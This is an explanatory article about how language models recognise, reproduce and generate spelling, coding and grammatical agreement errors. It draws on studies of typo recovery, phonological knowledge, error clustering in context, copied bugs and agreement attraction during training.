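Models usually understand misspelled words. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, traced how Llama 2 7B does so. They split words that are normally single tokens into fragments, such as "ca" and "ts" for "cats". After each layer, they compared the model's internal vector at the last fragment with every embedding in the vocabulary. They counted the word as recovered if the closest match was the intact word.

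The model had recovered more than 80% of the split words around layer 15 of 32. When the researchers introduced typos by swapping two letters, deleting one or inserting one, it recovered about 40% at its best layer and 66% in at least one layer, compared with 93.2% for the correctly spelled fragments. Wrong letters therefore do much more harm than extra splits, which do little by themselves. The measure is strict, though, because a model could represent roughly what a word means without its internal numbers being closest to that exact word.

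The recovery has two stages. In the first two layers, the last fragment takes in information from earlier fragments. A later part of each layer, which works on one position at a time, then adds the representation of the whole word, as if from an internal dictionary. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) found much the same stages in twelve models from eight families. The study used only words that have their own token, so it remains unclear whether rare words and names go through the same process.

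Models also represent whether a string is a word. Kaplan and colleagues shuffled fragments of real words into nonsense words, and a probe of the middle layers distinguished these from real words with up to 89% accuracy. The nonsense words were less like English than a typical misspelling is, so "definately" might be harder to distinguish from real words.

Tsuji and colleagues looked for individual components that handle typos in ten models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models had to name a word from its definition, for example "cygnet" from "a young swan". The researchers inserted a random letter or digit into important words of the definition. As a control, they split the correctly spelled words into as many fragments as the misspelled ones, such as "y" and "oung". They selected the 0.5% of neurons (single numbers computed inside a layer) whose activity rose most on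 typos compared with both the clean and the split versions.

Switching these neurons off in the smallest Gemma 2 model lowered its accuracy on definitions with a typo from 86% to 73%. Switching off the same number of random neurons left it at 87%. But accuracy on clean definitions also fell, from 100% to 84%, so the paper's name for them, "typo neurons", is too narrow. The researchers conclude that these neurons also handle general features of grammar and word structure. In the largest Gemma 2 model, accuracy on definitions with a typo fell much less, from 95% to 91%.

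All the models had many such neurons in their middle layers, which earlier research links to the use of wider context. The researchers infer that models use the rest of the passage to work out what a misspelled word should be. *Word Form Matters* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested the role of context more directly and found that it made little difference.

Researchers scrambled the inner letters of words in Wikipedia-style passages, turning "relationship" into "relatinioshp", and gave them to Llama models with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters. They compared the model's numbers for the scrambled word with those for the original, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The match was nearly perfect by the last layer when a quarter of the inner letters were scrambled, but reached only about 0.5 when all of them were. Blanking out every other word in the sentence barely changed these results.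 In the 70-billion-parameter model, the match for badly scrambled words got worse again in the later layers, possibly because the model came to treat them as different words.

The choice of words probably explains much of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues used only words of ten letters or more and kept the first and last letters in place. Such words are easy to identify without context. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) reports that only 1,372 of the nearly 1.1 million distinct words in the British National Corpus, a large collection of British texts, become identical to another word when the order of their inner letters is ignored.

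Those few include some very common ones, such as "form" and "from" or "three" and "there". A model can use context to tell these words apart. BERT, an older language model that fills in blanks, picked the right word in 96.58% of 2.55 million sentences using only the surrounding words. Context should matter just as much for homophone errors, where the wrong word is also a real one.

### Sound without hearing

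None of this explains why the wrong letter in "definately" is an "a". People write the "a" because of how the word sounds. A model that can't hear could arrive at the same spelling in two ways.

A model can learn a misspelling through repetition. The fragments of "definately" follow one another often enough in the training text for the model to learn the sequence, whatever made people write it. A model could also generalize from patterns in how words sound. Text contains a lot of indirect evidence about sound, including rhymes, puns, dictionary pronunciation guides, and misspellings. Every "definately" is evidence that an "i" and an "a" can sound alike in that position. A model that had learned such patterns could apply them to a word it had never seen misspelled.

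The clearest evidence of generalization comes from the choice between "a" and "an", which depends on sound, not spelling, as in "an hour" and "a university". In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, Kim and Lee (2026) studied this choice in small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. They trained a probe on words such as "banana" and "apple", where the first letter predicts the right article, and tested it on words where the first letter is misleading. The probe classified all 41 exceptions correctly for Llama, 39 of 41 for Qwen and 49 of 50 for Gemma, whereas a probe that had learned only about first letters would have got every one wrong.

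The researchers also invented tokens with embeddings that resembled those of real words, and varied only the one component that the probe had identified. When a model translated a Chinese sentence containing an invented token, its preference moved from "a" to "an" as they changed that component. The model couldn't have memorized an article for a token that had never occurred in its training text.

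Still, "a" and "an" are a favourable case, because text shows which one a word takes, as in "an hour". A model might learn which words take "an" without learning anything else about how they sound. Kim and Lee found similar effects in Korean, Turkish, Italian and French, but being good at choosing the right form did not make the models good at answering direct questions about sounds.

In *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025) trained a probe to predict which of 44 English speech sounds a word contains, using the word's embedding from a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters. The probe was correct for about 96% of single-token words, compared with 42% when they gave it random embeddings. But English letters predict many sounds, so some of this success may come from knowledge of letters.

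Their other experiments are harder to explain that way. The researchers asked the model for words that rhyme with "leet", and altered the embedding of "leet" by subtracting the probe's pattern for the "ee" sound and adding its pattern for the vowel in "bed". As they strengthened the change, the suggested rhymes tended to switch to the new vowel. They also found that one attention head, a component that moves information from one position to another, mattered far more for rhyming than any other. For "plush" it favoured an Arabic letter pronounced "sh", and for "clean" a piece of Hindi script pronounced "een", although neither shares any letters with the English word.

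The order of the patterns for different vowels partly matched the chart phoneticians use, which arranges vowels by tongue position. Some vowels were out of place. McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that this reflects how English speakers use those vowels, since many of them occur in diphthongs such as the one in "high".

Other results suggest that models' grasp of sound is narrow. People with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, sometimes substitute a similar-sounding word for the one they want. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) reports that models have trouble with different words from the ones on which patients make these errors, and that sound categories failed to emerge at any of 40 layers. The paper concludes that text statistics don't produce the kind of competition between similar-sounding words that people experience.

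This is compatible with the Llama results. A model may store the sounds of words and use them for rhymes without similar-sounding words interfering with one another when it chooses what to write. That interference causes people's homophone errors, so if models lack it, the homophone errors they make are more likely to be copies of human ones.

Chinese characters show pronunciation much less consistently than an alphabet does. In *Phonological Knowledge of Chinese Characters in Language Models* (2026), Qwen2.5 base models had to distinguish characters by pronunciation, with two options each time. They scored between 56.3% and 78.7% when the options differed in every part of the syllable, but only 51.1% to 55.7% when they differed in tone alone, which is close to guessing. The best model of any kind reached 72.7% on tone. Much of what models know about English sounds may therefore come from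 the alphabet.

### Telling repetition from generalization

Some model errors seem to come from sound. GPT-3 misspelled 80 tokens in the letter-by-letter test, and *The “spelling miracle”* lists 20 of the misspellings as phonetically plausible, including "ALINE" for "align", "DIABETIS" for "diabetes" and "COURAGIOUS" for "courageous". A few are less convincing, such as "AMASHED" for "amassed". But people write "diabetis" too, so many of these spellings could have been in GPT-3's training text.

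*How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) describes a model that was asked to imitate a Polish beginner who spells English by ear. It turned "Translate the following line" into "Translejt de following lajn". This follows Polish conventions, in which "j" stands for the sound of an English "y". The model probably hadn't memorized the whole phrase, but it could have seen the individual words before, and nobody checked. Imitating a bad speller on request is also different from misspelling a word unprompted.

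A better test would use misspellings that sound like the intended word but don't appear in the training text. Researchers could generate sound-based misspellings by rule, as Bi-Phone does. They could then test a model with open training data, such as Olmo 3, using only the misspellings that never occur in that data. Each misspelling would need a control that is equally far from the correct spelling and made of equally common fragments, but pronounced differently. For "physician", "fizzishan" might be paired with "fimmishan". If the model consistently gave the sound-alike a higher probability, the reason couldn't be that it had seen that misspelling repeatedly in training.

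Checking that a misspelling is absent from the training text is essential, because intuition is a poor guide to what a large body of text contains. In *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021) searched GPT-2's training text for wrong regular past tenses such as "teached" and "becomed". Child language researchers had often assumed that learners never encounter such forms. The text, which had 7.7 billion words, contained one for each of the 92 basic irregular verbs in English. Olmo 3's main training mix is several hundred times larger.

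Another approach would be to correct all the sound-based misspellings in a body of text and train a new model on it. If that model still assigned "definately" a higher probability than an arbitrary error such as "definotely", it must have learned about the sound from something else, such as rhymes or dictionaries. The experiment could be done with little compute, since Sato and Sasano trained their small model in 24 hours on a single graphics processor.

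No published study appears to have run either test on misspellings. Kim and Lee's work with invented tokens comes closest, but it concerns the choice of an article rather than spelling. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) finds that models show little of the sensitivity to parts of words that governs how people process invented words, which gives some reason to expect a weak result for misspellings.

For common misspellings, the answer may matter little in practice, because training rewards the same probabilities either way. Generalization would matter most for rare words, where people make many different errors and no single error occurs often enough for the model to learn it.

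### Errors from joining tokens

Some of the misspellings language models produce don't look like ones a person would make. GPT-2 wrote of an "efforteless and natural way" and of "atmospheric and oceansic carbon dioxide", and McCoy and colleagues found neither misspelling in its training text. A person might mistype "oceanic" as "ocaenic", or write "oceanick" if they didn't know the spelling, but hardly anyone would put a plural "s" before the "-ic".

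GPT-2 likely produced "oceansic" because it writes in tokens. It may have produced "oceans" first, but the sentence needed an adjective after "atmospheric and", and "ic" is a common adjective ending. A person would go back and delete the "s", but GPT-2 could only add to the text, so "ic" became a probable continuation even though the result was not a word.

GPT-2 produced other words that look patched together in the same way, such as "headswaters", "SQLes" and "watchmakers's". "752th" is closer to a human error because it adds the regular ending where English requires "752nd", much as a child says "teached".

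When GPT-3 spelled words letter by letter, it made other errors unlike human misspellings. It spelled "Thrones" as "THORNES", with the right letters in the wrong order, which fits the evidence that embeddings reveal which letters a token contains better than they reveal their positions. It also spelled "physicists" as "PHYSICIANS", as if it had retained only some of the word's meaning.

These last errors appeared because the task forced the model to write single letters. In ordinary prose, GPT-3 writes "physicists" as one token that already contains the correct spelling, so it can't make a typo partway through the word. As McCoy and colleagues suggest, this is probably why GPT-2 made fewer typos than the people whose writing they compared it with. To misspell a word that has its own token, a model has to build the wrong form from other tokens.

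## How the preceding text raises or lowers the rate of errors

Someone who finds "definately" in the first line of a forum post will expect more mistakes further down, because the error is evidence about who is writing. A language model likewise learns to assign a higher probability to misspellings after other misspellings, because they are more frequent there in its training data and training rewards it for matching those frequencies.

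### What a hundred words reveal about the writer

Suppose careful writers produce 90% of documents and make errors in 0.2% of their words, while careless writers produce the other 10% and make errors in 4%. These figures are invented. At the start of a document, the expected error rate is

0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 4% = 0.58%

Now suppose the first 100 words contain three errors. A careful writer makes 0.2 errors per 100 words on average and a careless writer makes 4. If errors occur independently, the Poisson formula approximates the probability of exactly k errors when the average is m:

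P(k) = mᵏ e⁻ᵐ / k!

The probability of three errors is about 0.0011 for a careful writer and 0.195 for a careless one. Under Bayes' rule, we multiply each probability by that group's share of documents, which gives 0.00098 and 0.0195. The careless group accounts for 95% of the total, so the expected error rate for the next word is 0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 0.2%, or about 3.8%.

| Errors in the first 100 words | Probability that the writer is careless | Expected error rate for the next word |
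|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 0.21% |
| 1 | 5% | 0.38% |
| 2 | 50% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 95% | 3.8% |

A single error in 100 words leaves the expected error rate lower than it was at the start, because the 99 correct words outweigh it. An error multiplies the odds that the writer is careless by 20, the ratio of a careless writer's error rate to a careful writer's, but the 99 correct words together divide those odds by about 45. If the first word of a document is wrong, the expected rate rises to 2.8%, because no correct words offset the error.

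Training rewards a model for producing probabilities close to the ones this calculation gives, whether or not the model carries it out. Real models can also distinguish far more than two kinds of writer, and they have other clues, such as legal phrasing or a forum signature.

The effect also depends on whether the error is a misspelling or a typing slip. In the earlier example, one group of people always misspells "definitely", and "definately" has a probability of 8% at the start of a document. A writer who has used "definately" once must belong to that group, which chooses it four times out of five, so its probability at the next attempt rises to 80%. Someone who mistypes the word as "definitrly" probably knows the spelling, so the slip should make other slips somewhat more likely without making "definitrly" itself likely.

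### Keeping to British or American spelling

To test whether models do this, researchers need to know how consistent the training text is. Misspellings take too many forms to count easily, but British and American spellings are easier to count because there are lists of them. Neither spelling is an error, but a text that begins with "labour" will probably also use "organisation". Nielsen, Kirov and Roark (2023), in *Spelling convention sensitivity in neural language models*, used a list of 1,706 word pairs to measure this consistency in both training text and models.

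They began with C4, the cleaned web text used to train a model called T5. They checked whether the spellings matched whenever two listed words occurred in the same passage. Of about 543 million such pairs, 74.6% were both American, 14.7% both British and 10.8% mixed. After a British spelling, another British one was nearly three times as likely as an American one, even though British spellings made up only about a fifth of the words counted. Mixed pairs sometimes come from more than one writer. Wikipedia's article on air locks once had both "vapor" and "vapour" in the same sentence, added years apart.

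To test the models, the researchers wrote sentences such as "My preferred words are flavour, harbour, and tree" and compared the probability of "harbour" with that of "harbor". In a second version, ten neutral words such as "flower" and "jump" separated the two test words. The models were GPT-2 and T5, which fills in gaps in a text instead of continuing it.

| | British spelling after an adjacent British word | British spelling after a more distant British word |
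|---|---|---|
| T5 | 61% | 52% |
| C4, its training text | 62% | 73% |
| GPT-2 | 64% | 51% |
| OpenWebText, an open version of its training text | 66% | 72% |

With adjacent words, both models came very close to the frequencies in their training text. With more distant words, the training text was more consistent and the models were less so. This comparison is a little unfair to the models, because distant pairs in ordinary prose come with many other clues to the writer's nationality, while the test sentences were odd lists of words. The first word still had a clear effect at a distance, where T5 gave the British spelling 52% after a British word and only 17% after an American one.

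Nielsen and colleagues also tested invented words such as "glavour" and "reptalise". T5 gave the British form a probability of 44% after a real British word and 32% after an American one, a much smaller difference than with real words. It had mostly learned which actual words occur together, and had learned the general pattern only weakly. If misspellings work the same way, a model is more likely to produce "seperate" after "definately" mainly because the two occur together in its training text.

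Further training on consistent text didn't easily fix this. The researchers trained T5 on a version of the British National Corpus in which every sentence followed either the British or the American convention, with equal amounts of each. The effect of a British word no longer faded with distance, but it was only 56% to 57% at both distances, and T5 became much less consistent after American words. T5 and GPT-2 are old, small models, and larger ones may well stay consistent with a writer's habits over longer stretches of text.

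### Bugs after bugs

Errors in computer code are easier to score than errors in prose, because software can run the code and check the result. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced Codex, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained on public code, and tested whether it wrote worse programs when its prompt contained bad ones.

The test used 158 short programming problems. For 30 of them, the researchers wrote solutions with a subtle bug. One such function is meant to list the planets between two others. It works for Jupiter and Neptune, but returns nothing if the planet farther from the Sun comes first. Before each new problem, the researchers placed three solved ones, either all correct or all subtly wrong. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples than after the correct ones, and the gap was wider for larger models. It also did better with correct examples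 than with none, much as 100 clean words lower the expected error rate in the example with two kinds of writer.

The same model wrote better code after good examples, so lack of ability can't explain the difference. The researchers think it unlikely that the buggy examples were unusual enough to confuse the model, because the bugs were ordinary ones, such as counting one step too few, and public code contains plenty of them. The gap also grew with model size, which counts against confusion because larger models should generally handle unusual examples better. In some runs the prompt told Codex to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs, but this helped only a little. Such an instruction is one more piece of evidence about what comes next, and three bad examples may outweigh it.

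Sometimes the preceding text is enough to identify a particular document. Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs*, collected 16,899 one-statement bugs that programmers had made and later fixed. They had models continue the code leading up to each bug. The largest Codex model wrote the programmer's original bug, word for word, 4,452 times and the fix 2,267 times. The remaining completions matched neither, and most of those in a sample checked by hand were wrong.

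The test used only places where a person had already made a mistake, so the two-to-one ratio doesn't show how often Codex writes bugs in general. The researchers also didn't plant errors in the preceding code, so the experiment mostly measures recall of known bugs. The bugs that Codex repeated had taken a median of 265 rounds of changes to fix, compared with 106 for those where it wrote the fix. Long-lived bugs may have appeared in the training text more times, so the buggy line would have followed the same code more often.

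Context could still change the outcome. When Jesse and colleagues inserted an automatically written comment describing what the next lines should do, Codex produced 5,329 bugs and 5,149 fixes, or about one bug per fix. The comment may have helped by describing the intended result, or by making the code look like the work of a more careful programmer. Comments generated from the buggy line itself also lowered Codex's ratio, to about 1.6 bugs per fix, which favours the second explanation. These comments improved the ratio for the smaller Codex model too, but worsened it for every model in the two other families tested, so the effect isn't general.

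A later study, *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2025), tested seven models on 546 bugs from Java projects and found the same kind of recall in GPT-4o. That model reproduced the original buggy line exactly 152 times and the fixed line exactly 151 times. Of its completions that were closer to the bug than to the fix, 83% were exact copies of the bug, compared with 38% for GPT-4 and 15% for the small Gemma-7B, so models differ greatly in how much they recall.

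### A model's own mistakes as context

A model also predicts from its own earlier output, so an error it makes is evidence about the writer, just as a person's error is.

An early error makes later errors more likely, but this doesn't necessarily raise the average error rate. If a model matched careful and careless writers exactly and wrote documents from scratch, drawing each word in proportion to its probability, about a tenth of its documents would be careless. Those would have errors in 4% of words, and the rest would have errors in 0.2%. An early clean stretch makes later errors less likely, and over many documents this cancels the effect of early errors. The average stays at 0.58% from the first word to the last, but the errors cluster in a few documents.

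The average rises if the model also makes errors that its training text doesn't account for, such as GPT-2's "oceansic". The model then responds to its own fault as if a careless person were writing, and adds human-like errors to its own. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a simple formula for errors that build up in this way. Let q be the error rate at each step when everything before it is correct, and let each expected earlier error add c to the probability of a new one. The error rate at step t is then approximately

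q × (1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹

With invented values of 0.2% for q and 0.02 for c, the error rate reaches about 1.4% at the hundredth word. The paper offers the formula as an intuition and doesn't fit it to data. In the formula, unlike in the example with two kinds of writer, correct words never lower the error rate, and the rate can rise above that of a careless writer.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured the effect directly in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, using arithmetic instead of spelling. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number. At every turn the user named a word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but their accuracy fell as the conversation went on.

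A model can do worse late in a long conversation because of the length itself or because of earlier mistakes in the text. To separate the two causes in one experiment, researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, a chosen share of them wrong. They scored each turn by whether the model added the right number to its previous total, so an old mistake didn't automatically make a later answer wrong. The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect after a fully correct history, so size had largely solved the problem of length, but they still got worse as the share of wrong answers rose.

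Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to produce likely continuations drifts "toward a personality that makes errors". They also compare the effect to the way models learn a task from examples in the prompt. A history of wrong sums works like examples of a task where the sums are supposed to be wrong. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations, and they may be nearly equivalent for predicting text.

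Models that write out their reasoning before answering did much better. With this feature on, the accuracy of Qwen3 models was still stable at turn 100, even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, even when they aren't the most likely continuation. Another is that these models work out each turn afresh, and their written reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers. Deleting the earlier history also helped models without the feature, which supports the second explanation.

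Reasoning doesn't protect a model in every setting. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 8 kinds of reasoning task, with failed attempts at the problem in the prompt. Performance fell by 10% to 20%, and the new attempts contained errors with a similar structure to the old ones. The effect persisted when the models received outside feedback on the failed attempts, and even when they successfully checked the attempts themselves. The results may differ from those on the arithmetic task because a model keeping a running total can ignore every old answer except the last, while a failed attempt at the same problem contains steps that look worth reusing.

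*Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that mistakes in the context can mislead models even on problems they usually solve. It compares each model's accuracy on spatial puzzles with and without a user mistake in the prompt. If mistakes affected mainly the puzzles that a model already did poorly on, the two sets of scores should be strongly correlated. The correlation was only 0.22 for GPT-4.1, but 0.74 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.70 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the paper's conclusion fits GPT-4.1 much better than the other two. None of the three is among the strongest models now.

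Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained models on reasoning that contained artificial errors and their corrections in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. Even when a model caught its own error, it often repeated it. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found some ability to recover from an inserted error in every model tested, but success rates dropped by an average of 78.1% in models with fewer than 30 billion parameters and by 41.7% in larger ones. The exception was DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning and recovered far more often.

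These percentages don't apply to spelling, where the effect is probably much smaller. A wrong intermediate result spoils whatever depends on it, but nothing later in a letter depends on the "a" in "definately". A misspelling affects the following words only through what it implies about the writer.

### The pull towards common text

A model can also correct an error that it should have kept. In 2022 and 2023 a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, collected tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the winning entries, Resisting Correction. The prompt tells the model to repeat its input and gives two examples of sentences copied exactly. It then gives a sentence with a small flaw, such as "We suspect that larger language models will follow prios over directions." The prompt includes the copy up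 to "follow", and the test is whether the model gives "prios" a higher probability than "priors" as the next word.

Small models typically copied the error, and larger ones more often corrected it. A larger model has learned more firmly that "priors" is a word and "prios" isn't. Post-training made the problem worse in two families of models, although it was meant to make them better at following instructions. People agreed with the intended answer on every item in the sample they checked.

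The trend with model size varied. Four families showed signs of recovery among their largest models, though DeepMind's Chinchilla was the only one whose largest model did better than its smallest. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested still larger models on all eleven winning tasks and found that performance recovered on six. With a single demonstration in the prompt, every task showed either a recovery or a flat trend.

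The two copied sentences in the example from McKenzie and colleagues contain no errors, so they are equally consistent with copying a sentence exactly and with copying it while fixing any errors. They are also evidence of a careful writer. A third example that kept a typo in the copy would have pointed clearly to exact copying.

The same pull toward probable text affects tasks that have nothing to do with spelling. *Embers of Autoregression* tested GPT-4 on tasks with one correct answer and varied how probable that answer was as text. When GPT-4 had to reverse a list of words, it succeeded 97% of the time if the result was a likely sentence and 53% of the time if it was an unlikely one. In another task, it had to swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it. Given a jumbled sentence that began "It few with it to lying", it wrote "It flew with a few kinds to take the lying", changing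 "few" to "flew" and rearranging much of the rest into something closer to English.

Unlikely sentences lowered GPT-4's accuracy more when it had to write them than when it had to read them. When it put sentences into a simple cipher, its accuracy was 21% for likely sentences and 11% for unlikely ones. When it decoded a cipher, and so had to write the sentences themselves, its accuracy was 51% for likely sentences and 13% for unlikely ones. This fits the evidence that models usually understand a misspelled word but have trouble reproducing it letter for letter.

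Training for reasoning weakens this pull but doesn't remove it. McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests with OpenAI's o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). It did better than earlier models on many of them, but its accuracy at decoding the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. It also tended to use more tokens when the answer was unlikely.

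### Which influence is stronger

Both influences follow from predicting the next word, and the Bayesian example shows how they can coexist. Even a writer whom the context shows to be careless gets 96% of words right. The correct spelling therefore remains the most probable choice for almost every word, and the prediction at any one position usually follows common text. Context matters far more over a whole page. A careful writer has an 82% chance of writing 100 words without an error, compared with 2% for a careless writer.

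This partly reconciles the experiments. Resisting Correction scores a single word, and "priors" is by far the more common choice. The Codex test scores whole programs, where a single mistake can make the result wrong. But the Codex researchers also used a low temperature, which favours the most probable tokens, so small increases in unlikely errors would hardly have affected the results. In some places, therefore, the buggy examples must have made a mistake about as probable as the correct code, or more so. Forgetting a special case, as in the planets function, is a likely example because programmers do it so often.

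A misspelling becomes the most probable choice only when the context favors that particular misspelling. A writer who has already used "definately" twice will probably use it again. When the model recognizes a passage from its training text, it will probably reproduce the error the passage contained there, as with the copied bugs. A list of examples that preserve typos makes the model more likely to preserve the next one. Several unrelated slips don't favor any particular error, so they raise the probability of every wrong form only slightly.

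Text farther back in the context has less influence, at least in small models like T5 and GPT-2. Larger Codex models were affected more by buggy examples, and larger models in the Inverse Scaling Prize corrected more typos. Both effects grow with size because a better predictor captures more of the habits of particular writers and the usual form of each word. After a page with several assorted slips and two uses of "definately", such a model would predict a few new slips in unpredictable places, correct spellings for nearly all the other words, and another "definately".

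## Grammar errors that may not be copied from people

People and language models both sometimes write "the key to the cabinets are on the table", an error called agreement attraction. Models could have learned this error from people who made it, but they could also have learned it from correct sentences alone, because "are" often comes right after a plural noun in correct English. This makes agreement attraction a good case for asking whether a human-like error has to come from human errors in the training text.

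### Why people make the error

A noun such as "cabinets" is called an attractor when it differs in number from the subject and the verb agrees with it instead. Kathryn Bock and Carol Miller first studied the effect systematically in 1991, by having people listen to the start of a sentence, repeat it and complete it. Linzen and Leonard (2018) used a simpler method in *Distinct patterns of syntactic agreement errors in recurrent networks and humans*. They recruited 384 people, showed them openings such as "The demo tape from the popular rock singers", and asked them to choose between "is" and "are".

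People chose wrongly about 7% of the time even when both nouns were singular or both were plural, probably because their attention lapsed. The error rate rose to 22.6% for openings such as "The demo tape that promoted the rock singers", where the plural noun is in a relative clause. It was somewhat higher when the plural noun was in a prepositional phrase, as in "from the popular rock singers". A singular noun after a plural subject caused fewer errors.

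Attraction also affects reading. People read "were" faster in "The key to the cabinets were rusty" than in "The key to the cabinet were rusty", although both sentences are wrong. The effect is small or absent in correct sentences.

The leading explanation is that a reader who reaches "were" in "the key to the cabinets were" searches working memory for a plural subject. Each noun matches only partly, because "key" is the subject but singular and "cabinets" is plural but not the subject. The search therefore sometimes returns "cabinets", and the sentence seems fine. If the verb is "was", "key" matches fully and the search rarely fails.

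In one of the other theories, the plural marking of "cabinets" spreads to the whole phrase "the key to the cabinets". Arehalli and Linzen (2024) note in *Neural Networks as Cognitive Models of the Processing of Syntactic Constraints* that each theory fits some of the experiments but not all of them.

### How correct sentences can teach the wrong verb

The simplest explanation for attraction errors in language models is that the models copy them from people. The training text contains people's attraction errors, and training rewards a model for predicting them as often as they occur.

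The other explanation is that a model relies on nearby words before it has learned the full rule. Suppose an error-free text has a plural noun right before "is" or "are" 100 times. In 95 cases, the noun is the subject and the verb is "are". In the other 5, the noun is part of a phrase like "to the cabinets", the subject is singular, and the verb is "is". A model that could use only the preceding word would minimize its loss by giving "are" a 95% probability every time. It would then almost always choose the wrong verb after "The key to the cabinets", even though the text never contains that error. Like GPT-2's "752th", the error comes from applying a pattern that is usually right.

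A third possibility is that the model generates the error itself, but for a partly human-like reason. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier words. Arehalli and Linzen cite work suggesting that attention can confuse similar nouns much as human memory does.

### Errors that appear and fade during training

If a model copies an error from its training text, its error rate should approach the rate in that text during training and stay there. An error that comes from a shortcut should instead appear when the model learns the shortcut and fade as the model learns the rule.

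Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, tracked subject-verb agreement during the training of the PolyPythia models, which have between 14 and 410 million parameters. Each size comes in ten versions with different random starting values and data orders, and copies of each version were saved at many points in training. The researchers gave the models openings such as "The athlete near the bikes" and counted a model as correct if it gave the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. They scored each combination of singular and plural nouns separately.

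The models went through three phases in choosing between "is" and "are". At first they gave "is" the higher probability almost everywhere, so they were right about nearly all singular subjects and wrong about nearly all plural ones. "Is" occurs about 2.06 billion times in their training text, and "are" 816 million times.

Between roughly training steps 128 and 512, the models began to make the verb agree with the nearest noun before it. Accuracy rose sharply for plural subjects that stood alone or were followed by a plural noun. It stayed low for plural subjects followed by a singular noun and fell sharply for singular subjects followed by a plural noun, as in "the key to the cabinets are". After that, accuracy improved in every condition.

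For other verbs, the models first favoured the plural form instead, because it is more common. "Know", for example, occurs 131 million times in the training text and "knows" 11 million times. When the models started matching the verb to the noun just before it, accuracy fell for phrases like "the athletes near the bike". The phases generally came later for verbs such as "admires", which the tokenizer splits in two. To predict the second token of "admires" from the noun, a model has to look back two tokens instead of one.

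The size of the possible reductions in loss may explain this order. A model that always gives "is" a probability of 72%, its share of all uses of "is" and "are", has an average loss of about 0.86 bits on the choice between them. Using the preceding noun, which gives the right verb 95% of the time in the invented text, cuts the loss to 0.29 bits. The full rule can reduce the loss by only the remaining 0.29 bits, and it is much harder to learn.

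Most of this was not visible in the average over all conditions, which improved little at first and then rose fairly steadily. Michaelov and Arnett call their analysis exploratory, and it covers only small models and attractors in prepositional phrases. But the order of the phases agrees with broader evidence. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared simple word counts with the predictions of 1,418 saved copies of models, including two designs other than the transformer. In every design, predictions first resembled the frequencies of single words, then those of two-word sequences, then those of longer ones.

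Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021) showed in *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers* that frequency is a cause of the errors. They trained the model BERT from scratch several times, varying how often particular verb forms appeared, and its agreement predictions changed accordingly. BERT also often chose the correct verb form for subject-verb pairs that never occurred together in its training text, so it had learned something more general than a list of pairs.

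Copying is a poor explanation for the middle phase, because the errors increased and then decreased although the training text contained human errors throughout. The scoring method also makes copying unlikely. If people wrote "are" after "The key to the cabinets" as often as 20% of the time, a model that matched them would give "are" a probability of 20% and "is" 80%, which Michaelov and Arnett would count as correct. A model would fail their test by copying only if the wrong verb were more common than the right one in its training text.

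Copying could still account for some of the small probability that a fully trained model gives to the wrong verb. This test can't detect that, because it records only which verb has the higher probability.

### Attraction without human errors to copy

A more direct approach is to train a model on text that contains no agreement errors. Linzen and Leonard came close to this with 1.27 million sentence openings from Wikipedia. They used software to identify each verb's subject and left out every case where the subject and verb disagreed. They then trained networks to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural.

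The networks made no errors when the two nouns had the same number, apart from a few excluded items with rare or oddly punctuated words. When the nouns differed in number, the error rate in the worst condition was 30% for small networks and 24% for larger ones. Some human errors may have passed the filter, since the software could have mistaken "cabinets" for the subject of "are" and found nothing wrong, but a few such errors seem unlikely to have caused error rates this high.

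The networks also made errors in different places from people, which suggests that they didn't copy these errors from people. They made far more errors when the attractor was in a relative clause than when it was in a prepositional phrase, while people tended slightly the other way. They also made more errors with two plural attractors than with one, while the second attractor made no difference for people. Linzen and Leonard traced much of this to the networks processing relative clauses as if they were always short. Adding "extremely hungry" to "The lion that the tigers ate" made "tigers" less likely to affect the main verb, apparently because the networks treated the clause as finished sooner.

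These networks were LSTMs, an older design that reads one word at a time and compresses everything it has read into a fixed-length list of numbers. They also predicted only whether the verb was singular or plural. However, transformers trained on artificial data make similar errors.

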